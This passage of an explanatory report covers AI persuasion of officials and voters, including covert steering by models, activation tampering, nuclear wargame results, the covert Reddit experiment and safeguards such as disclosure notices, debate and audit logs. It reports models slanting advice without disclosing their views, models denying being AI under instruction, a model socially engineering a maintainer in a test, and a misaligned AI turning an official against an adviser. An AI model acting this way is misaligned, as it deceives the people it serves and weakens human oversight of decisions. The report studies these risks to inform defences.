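Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly repeated users' own opinions with better arguments. Grok's replies argued most strongly for the model's own view. When users asked whether governments should cancel student debt, for example, all six of its replies began with "No", whichever side the user favoured. Claude and Muse usually declined to reach a conclusion, but apparently for different reasons, since in the forced choice Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%.

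All six models pushed their own views more than four times harder on moral questions than on policy ones. When the decision was the user's own, the user's influence on the advice fell by about half a point on average, while the model's stayed the same. An official who tells a model that a decision is real and urgent may therefore get advice that depends less on the official's opinion, although the researchers did not test urgency.

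To find out whether this steering was covert, Pradhan and colleagues had two models classify the replies. In the hypothetical conversations, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user disagreed with the model, compared with 16% when they agreed. Only 15% of the critical replies mentioned that the model had a view. The share was 42% for Claude and 1% or less for both Grok and Muse.

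"Covert" is too strong a word for some of these replies. A user who reads "No, governments should not cancel student debt" knows that Grok disagrees, but the classifiers counted such replies as undisclosed unless Grok presented the verdict as its own opinion. Claude's advice on organising a small team's code is better described as covert, because Claude told users on both sides that it was testing their view, then favoured the same option both times.

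Some of the questions were also less contested than the researchers intended. One was whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, and another was whether an executive should secretly read a competitor's confidential plans. A good human adviser would criticise one side of those questions more than the other, so part of the gap between 46% and 16% may be due to sound advice.

For the three models whose internal workings are open to inspection, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which side the model had picked. Ministral followed users' political views almost completely, but on policy questions the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a baseline.

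They then altered that internal activity to push against the model's own side. Qwen's advice switched sides, with its average score going from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also switched, but Muse's barely changed. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so disturbing the models was not enough to cause the reversals. At full strength, the targeted change garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but at half strength 96% were usable and the advice still moved in the same direction.

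An attacker who controlled the computers running an open model could reverse its advice without changing its instructions or documents, which are the first things an investigator would check.

### Influence without instructions to persuade

Pradhan and colleagues measured the content of the advice without involving human users. Few researchers have tested whether such slants change people's political views when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade, and their results are mixed. Pradhan and colleagues cite *Biased AI can influence political decision-making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a model's advice changes people's judgements even when they know it comes from a machine. But they also cite a 2026 study by Aldahoul and colleagues, which suggests that ordinary conversation, with no deliberate steering, can have an effect too small to detect.

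The second finding fits the lottery and book-buying experiments, in which chatbots had little or no detectable influence unless the researchers told them to persuade.

Small effects could still matter if many officials use the same model. In the earlier hypothetical, where officials' support for an action follows a bell curve, a shift of one point instead of ten would raise the share who act from 15.9% to 16.9%. That increase is negligible for someone trying to sway a particular minister, but it would add up across thousands of decisions because the model would shift every office in the same direction. Models that repeat officials' own opinions back to them would not push them in a common direction.

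### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have also simulated nuclear crises to test what models choose, but these simulations do not measure how models affect a human leader's decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A model could still draft the options that a leader chooses between without breaking such a commitment.

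Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and an accident occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

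| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

Models sometimes became less aggressive, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing.

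GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield) 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. In its two all-out wars, it had chosen a lesser but still extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated.

If an AI adviser behaved the same way, a short deadline in a crisis could make its advice more aggressive just when its user had the least time to question it. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The models were also playing a game that somebody had to win, and Payne had described one of the two powers as having risk-tolerant leaders, so some of the aggression may have come from the models playing their assigned roles well.

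In a test closer to advice, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a decision from a fixed list in each of 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They repeated each version of a scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

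Averaged across the models, the combined rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. That difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points each for GPT and GLM. It made no reliable difference for the other five models. An aide who wanted a more forceful recommendation could sometimes get one by describing the crisis in more alarming terms.

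The aide could often get a different answer by asking again. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% they recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A leader who saw only that answer would not know that the model had also given different ones.

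Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of human experts facing the same scenarios. Both cite an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether any of these tendencies would change what a human decides.

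## Persuasion outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments on political opinion, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and read what it wrote. Voters and ministers do not have to do either. A model could therefore beat champion debaters in an experiment and still change very little elsewhere, because few people choose to listen to it.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich had language models, including GPT-4o, write replies there from anonymous accounts, without telling the forum's users. According to Linch, these accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds.

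The models also posed as invented characters, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people they argued with had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The deception came to light in 2025, and the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash, so its results have had less scrutiny than published ones.

Linch points out that a real attacker would lie too, but the lies may explain much of the AI accounts' success. Few people will dispute a stranger's story of being raped, and a human user who made up the same story might also have persuaded many people. The forum's users had also asked strangers to change their minds, so the AI accounts didn't have to win their attention. A minister's staff would be harder to persuade, because they could look up a supposed trauma counsellor before passing on the message.

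Linch also takes the result as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile. On a bell curve, the two results are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. However, OpenAI measured how good the arguments seemed, while the Zurich researchers counted changed minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings seldom predict how well a message persuades.

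### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a more careful field test. The researchers built a full-featured chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For one group, they instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose what to talk about.

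After eight weeks, the slanted chatbot had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the people who had used the normal chatbot then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The slanted chatbot shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the persuasive conversation shifted it by 21.

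Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Being assigned to the slanted chatbot raised the share of people who received its argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about:

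0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The slanted chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the earlier evidence that models persuade by delivering a lot of material.

Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect either. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over time, and people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to argue its case heard over twice as many arguments, but their views didn't shift any further. The effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey. That could mean each remark had a small effect that soon faded, although these people were not a random group.

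People with the slanted chatbot noticed the slant to some extent. They rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it and used it about as much as the other participants did.

### What it costs to get someone to talk

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, states that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. The numbers match an advertising test by Chen and colleagues, who offered people on Meta's social networks $1 to talk with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people; 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

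Most of the other 8,000 or so people probably scrolled past the advertisement, as people do with nearly all advertisements, rather than refusing to talk politics. The 0.9% rate shows how hard it is to recruit strangers this way, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot they already use.

Chen and colleagues used this test and two others to estimate what it costs to change one vote:

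cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people who change their minds

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
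| Chatbot, recruiting through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The journal version, which Simon cites, gives a range of $48 to $75 per vote for chatbots. Chatbots look cheaper on these figures, but the result depends heavily on two assumptions. In the researchers' first experiment, a chatbot and a human's video each still had an effect of about five percentage points a month later. The researchers assumed that the chatbot would do just as well in the real world, but that a video would keep only 1% of its effect because viewers wouldn't have to pay attention. They had asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would cut the cost of a vote won by video to about $7 ($0.05 ÷ 0.007). If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cheapest votes would cost about $340 each.

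The second assumption is the price of advertising. Chen and colleagues used $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals had suggested, but Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. At those prices, a vote won by video would cost between $5 and $16, even if the video kept only 1% of its effect. The researchers deliberately chose figures unfavourable to video, so their estimate is a poor basis for claiming that chatbots are cheaper.

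They also tested older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were only about as persuasive as the videos. Chen and colleagues later tested newer models, which were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Greater persuasiveness should lower the cost of each vote, but it would not make people more willing to start a conversation.

The estimates also show how low reach can cancel out a large effect. If 130 million Americans saw the $1 offer, about 1.1 million, or less than 1%, would have a conversation, and some 57,000 would change their votes. That is 0.044% of those who saw the offer, slightly below the 0.05% assumed for video, even though the chatbot is a hundred times as persuasive as the video once a conversation starts.

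### Campaigns and influence operations in 2026

Political campaigns expanded their use of chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

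In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which runs such chatbots, said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. That is lower than the reply rate, possibly because the firm texted the same people several times or because many replies didn't lead to a conversation. These figures come from a company selling the service, and none measures whether anyone changed their vote.

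Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a lower reply rate of 1.7% from one campaign and concludes that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

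This is weak evidence about persuasive conversation. Most of the money went on pictures and video that AI had made cheaper to produce, which is a different skill from answering a voter's objections. Polls also miss for many reasons, and an effect of realistic size would be invisible in them. Suppose a campaign texted every voter, 1.7% replied, and 5% of those changed their votes:

0.017 × 0.05 = 0.00085

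That is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the polls were off by about four points, so the result would look the same whether the chatbots had no effect or were as persuasive as in the experiments. It does support Tadepalli's more practical point that chatbots have not yet given campaigns much power over elections.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. In its first report on such operations, in 2024, OpenAI rated five of them on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and none scored above 2. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report predates the models that beat professional persuaders. And because the scale measures public spread, an operation that privately won over one official would score very low.

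More recent uses often target particular people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists state-linked actors who used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and extremist groups that used it to expand their recruitment. AISI also reported that, in one of its own tests in 2026, a model used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source software project. AISI says such examples don't show how effective AI influence is in general.

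### Why the gap exists

Several researchers think the main obstacle is attention. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is much harder. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, writing about their own British experiments, doubted that many people would choose to sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Velez and colleagues quote this warning and also report Anthropic data showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026.

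*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep following little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. It also predicts that AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce material and monitor people, and by letting governments build their preferred narratives into the models they control. Those governments would not need to seek out an audience, because people would come to the models themselves.

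Frequent exposure may make up for weak arguments. *Exposure matters more than persuasiveness* (Downes, 2026) discusses a *Nature* article whose main point is that people are influenced more by unpersuasive content they see repeatedly than by persuasive content they seldom see. Researchers who hold exposure constant when they measure persuasion would miss this effect. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, people who heard the argument more often did not change their views any more than others did. This is only a partial counterexample, because even they heard the argument only about twice on average.

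With moderate uncertainty, Linch places current models below the median professional, mainly because their effects in the world seem small, and trusts this impression more than the experiments. This judgment is reasonable for persuasion in Linch's broad sense, but it doesn't contradict the finding that models are better once a conversation has started.

The real-world record might understate what models can do because measurement is poor, as with the polls, and adoption is slow. NPR reports that Convos, a company that sells AI texting, helped ten campaigns in 2025 and had signed up only about half of the 100 it wanted for 2026. Many of the candidates who do use such tools prefer not to say so, which makes any effect harder to study.

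The third reason is that no field test has yet used the models' full ability to persuade. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, which told it to be restrained, and gave it no extra training in persuasion. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. The restraint is therefore a weakness of the test, but it is also partly realistic for covert persuasion.

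These replies are a reason not to assume that the gap will last, but they don't show that it is already closing. Covert campaigns can leave very little public evidence whether they succeed or fail, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests that effective AI persuasion is rare.

### Officials who are already listening

The attention problem largely disappears when an official asks a chatbot for help with a decision, as some ministers and many military staff already do. Politics may be a tiny share of what the public discusses with Claude, but ministers would probably discuss it more often because it is their job.

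A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they randomly assigned to give either a balanced account or a more favourable one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The slanted chatbot had about five times as much effect when people had to discuss its subject as when the subject had to come up in conversation.

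In the earlier hypothetical, officials act only if their support is at least one standard deviation above the group's initial average, so 15.9% would act without any persuasion.

| How the chatbot reached people | Shift (standard deviations) | Officials who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted chatbot, people chose their own topics | 0.034 | 16.7% |
| Slanted chatbot, researchers set the topic | 0.168 | 20.3% |
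| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 26.1% |

The middle row is the best guide to a tampered adviser, but only a rough one. The participants were voters with no decision to make, and the two subjects were different. An official might also consult the adviser many times about the same decision, and could not easily switch to another chatbot if the ministry provided only one.

An outside persuader faces most of the obstacles that campaigns do, and some extra ones. Staff read a minister's messages first, and the minister hears from rival sources afterwards. Secrecy is another obstacle, because an outsider who doesn't know a decision is pending cannot time an argument or address the evidence behind it. During a two-minute emergency, a stranger has almost no chance of being heard.

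But a low reply rate is less reassuring when the persuader needs only one reply. At a rate of 1.7%, a spy who wrote to 200 officials would expect about three replies. Officials are probably more guarded than voters, and a reply is only the start of persuasion. The false IT workers also show that an outsider can sometimes become an insider, perhaps with access to the systems that advise officials.

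The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence its target's allies, constituents and social media as well as the target. The problem of reach applies again to constituents, because the AI would have to persuade a great many people who aren't listening. Influencing a minister's five closest aides would be much easier, especially if they all used the same chatbot to prepare their advice.

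Secrecy also helps a persuasive adviser that already has access to the secret network. A commander planning a classified operation can discuss it with only a few people, so the adviser would have the commander's attention and very little competition. Outside experts who might spot a slanted assessment will never see it.

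## Safeguards and the evidence for them

The European Union, Google and OpenAI each have an official definition of harmful manipulation, but only the EU's mentions high-stakes decision-makers. Researchers have run most trials of safeguards on members of the public rather than on such decision-makers, and several of the safeguards that work need more time than an emergency allows.

### How regulators and developers define the danger

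The EU's definition appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the AI Act. The definition covers the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, and names large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets. The word "strategic" seems to imply a purpose, so the definition might not cover a model whose flattery accidentally led a minister to adopt a bad plan.

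Companies that sign the code must assess harmful manipulation alongside three other risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. For each risk, they must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The drafters assumed the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this kind of risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The small Llama model that became as persuasive as an early GPT-4o in the British study took far fewer calculations to train, so the rules would probably not cover anyone who built a persuasive model that way.

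Google added manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends protecting such a model from theft about as strongly as one that could help people build biological weapons. It decided against stronger protection because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Those reasons apply better to an election campaign than to a commander who has two minutes to act on a warning from an AI adviser that someone has tampered with. Google also classes manipulation as misuse by people, so the threshold doesn't cover a model that manipulates its overseers for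 its own aims. A separate threshold covers models that could evade oversight.

OpenAI went the other way in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits its closest tracking to risks that meet five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
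2. **Measurable.** Tests can track how close a model is to enabling that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could realistically reach that scale.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not say which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. It now relies on rules against manipulating political views, a ban on using its products for campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

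The decision is easier to defend for mass persuasion than for high-stakes decisions. A shift in public opinion is usually slow and partly reversible, so it fails the fifth criterion. An order to launch a missile meets the third and fifth criteria, but the case is weaker on the second, because nobody has a good test, and on the fourth, because human aides have always been able to mislead commanders.

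Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). Such training is one way to make a model more persuasive.

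In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy, and it does not mention ministers or operators. The framework sets three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which seems to conflict with the EU code's requirement for measurable levels. However, the document is only a public summary, and OpenAI may have given regulators more detail.

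OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing it beforehand. That argument is reasonable for an influence operation that runs thousands of accounts, but monitoring is much less likely to catch a single AI adviser that has been tampered with and whose conversations look like ordinary briefing work.

Anthropic manages its most serious risks through its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which relies on published risk reports and outside reviewers. The policy has no section on persuasion, though a risk report could still cover it.

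### What a test would have to show

Neither Google's framework nor OpenAI's gives a figure that would show a model had crossed a manipulation threshold. Google has come closest to publishing a test. When it introduced its threshold, a representative told Axios that it had developed evaluations with human participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) later presented its nine manipulation experiments as part of the same effort. Those experiments can show that a model changes beliefs and behaviour, but not that severe harm would follow, because the participants were members of the public with a few pounds at stake.

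A test for high-stakes decisions would need professionals, a realistic task and a pass mark chosen in advance. The simulator drill for control-room crews, proposed earlier, could serve as one. Suppose that 5% of crews take a dangerous action when their adviser is honest, and a developer declares that a rise to 20% with a manipulative adviser would cross the threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the number of crews needed in each group is about:

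7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 72

The multiplier 7.84 is standard for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few plants have close to 144 crews, so several operators would have to take part. The study would be large, but no larger than many medical trials.

### Labels and disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) had already found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested labels in conversation. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot, and the study varied only what appeared on the screen around it.

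| What people saw | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it. It gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

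A notice revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut persuasion by about half. It quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and an instruction to hide its purpose. People who saw the notice argued back more, which fits Tomaino's idea that people are easier to persuade when they don't bother to argue with an AI. The researchers can't tell which part of the notice worked, and the instruction to hide the chatbot's purpose may have put people off more than the fact that it had one.

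The full notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points. Costello and colleagues' test of an advance warning could only just have detected an effect of that size, which may be why they found no clear effect.

A label saying that an adviser is an AI would not help the officials who consult it, because they already know. Showing them the adviser's instructions would help more. A ministry could require its supplier to display the instructions and have an independent party confirm that they are genuine. This would expose an attacker who had added a line to the instructions, but not one who had planted a false document or altered the model itself. Officials might also stop reading a notice they saw every day, whereas the people in the experiment saw it once.

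An official who receives messages from a stranger could ask whether the sender is human. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested how six models answer that question in text. They combined 20 wordings of the question with 35 sets of instructions and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests of each model.

With ordinary instructions, most of the six models admitted to being AI nearly every time they were asked. Giving them a human character to play, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% for most of them. Telling them never to say they were AI cut it to below 1.5% for all six. The team, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then added an instruction to always admit being AI when asked, but models that were also told never to say so admitted it less than 25% of the time.

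Several of the models were old by late 2026, and each test asked only one question, whereas a real official could keep asking. Gausen and colleagues propose training models to be honest about their identity in a way that a customer's instructions cannot override. That could help with commercial models, but a foreign intelligence service could retrain an open model to lie. Officials should therefore still check a stranger's identity another way, such as by phoning the organisation the stranger claims to work for.

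### Warnings, training and a first judgement

General warnings seem to do little. People in the drone simulation deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes, and flawed advice misled the Pakistani doctors despite their training. But warning cues shown with the advice helped doctors in a later trial. That result and the one on revealing a chatbot's instructions suggest that warnings work better when they appear at the moment of use and give people something specific to look for. None of these trials directly compared general and specific warnings.

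Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations of its answers did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so busy staff may look for ways around them.

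Answering before seeing a model's advice does not offer much protection by itself. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and the system's wrong advice still swayed many of them. The practical benefit may be having a record of the person's original view. If a minister writes "keep the dam open" on Monday and signs a closure order on Tuesday after consulting a chatbot, colleagues can ask what changed.

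### An adviser for the other side

In theory, rival advisers reveal more than one adviser does. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story. The judges could not read the story, but they could see quotations that software had checked against it. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with the debates and 60% without help. Judges that were weaker language models did so 76% of the time with the debates and 48% without help.

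Later results are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges were always more accurate with debate than with a single adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate also improved on judges answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

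Debate helped when the debaters had read material that the judge had not, and a minister is usually in the judge's position. But both debaters in Khan and colleagues' study had the complete story. If someone has removed the seepage report from the file on a dam, two advisers who rely on that file can't mention it. The advisers therefore need separate access to the evidence, and preferably different suppliers.

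In the experiment with military cadets, nearly all of those who had followed the assistant's first recommendation changed their answer again when it argued for the opposite. Some of them may have followed whichever argument they heard last. An official should probably read the arguments for both options together, or at least not let one adviser choose the order.

### Independent fact-checking

Correcting false claims can work very well, as it did in the conspiracy experiments. The most persuasive conversations contain many errors that a minister's staff could find and correct.

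Fact-checking is much weaker against a persuader that selects true facts. Since GPT-4o kept 64% of its usual effect when it had to be accurate, a perfect fact-checker that only removed false claims might have cut the effect by about a third. The checker also needs to look for omissions, for example by comparing the briefing on the dam with the full list of inspection reports. That requires access to the original records and enough knowledge to recognise a gap.

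### Comparing a model with a public debate

Fact-checking does not settle whether a model's overall influence is good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging that influence against deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The same citizens are then surveyed again. The idea is that people who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

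The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models, three-quarters of them about the proposals and the rest about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction, but only among people who had talked about the proposals. The six models had similar effects, even though people liked some much more than others.

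However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not change detectably after conversations with the models, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do, although they did not test this. If they are right, ministers who each consult a chatbot before a cabinet meeting might find it harder to agree than ministers who had talked to one another.

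There are several objections to using these polls as a standard, and the researchers raise most of them:

- Experts choose the briefing material, so no poll is completely free of bias.
- The ideal of open debate among equals comes from Western liberal democracies, and all the data are American.
- Old polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration for this reason.
- A model might know something that the people in the poll did not, and would score badly for correctly changing people's minds.
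- A model can push people in the same direction as a poll for worse reasons, such as flattery or false claims.

The benchmark also averages over many questions, so it is a poor defence against a targeted attack. If an attacker slanted a model's advice on one proposal out of 65, the model's answers on the other 64 and its overall score would hardly change. No deliberative poll exists for a secret military operation, but a ministry could borrow the method. It could give one group of officials an AI briefing and a similar group a day with rival human experts, then investigate any question on which the groups reached different conclusions.

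### Procedures that don't depend on resisting persuasion

The safeguards described so far are all meant to make a person harder to mislead. An organisation can also assume that someone will sometimes be misled, and stop the error from becoming a decision.

The most familiar way to do this is to require several people to approve a decision. As the earlier calculation showed, most of the benefit disappears if the approvers all rely on the same model, so the organisation has to give them different sources of information. For the dam, one approver could use the AI briefing, another could read the inspection reports and a third could speak to the engineer on site.

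A persuasive model might attack this arrangement directly. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI telling an official that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them, and offering evidence. The official might then stop consulting the one person who could expose the deception. Requiring the second opinion is safer than leaving it to the official, because the requirement still applies after the official has lost trust in the adviser.

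Keeping a log of prompts and answers lets other people examine the advice later. Without one, outsiders can't tell what Claude suggested to Germany's digital minister. Logs work much better against repeated slanting than against a single attack. Suppose auditors check a random 5% of an adviser's answers and recognise every slanted one they read. If the adviser slants 100 answers, the chance that they catch at least one is:

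1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

If the adviser slants only one answer, the chance of catching it is 5%. Auditors should therefore check every answer that feeds into an irreversible decision and sample the rest. The log also needs to include the adviser's instructions and the documents it read, and the supplier should not be able to edit the log.

Delay gives the other safeguards time to work. It may also let some of the persuasion wear off, although researchers have mostly measured fading over weeks or months, not overnight. Waiting is risky if the dam really is unsafe. A reversible step, such as lowering the water level for a week, may protect people downstream while someone checks the evidence.

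### Why a human decision is not enough

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is valuable because it rules out a system that launches by itself and lets a person doubt a false alarm and refuse to act.

But the promise covers only who makes the decision, so a model could still influence what that person believes. Suppose a model estimates the chance that an incoming attack is real, summarises the intelligence and drafts three options for a president. If it leaves out the option of waiting for a second radar station to confirm the attack, the president may choose a strike they would otherwise have rejected, and both governments would still have kept their promise because a human made the decision.

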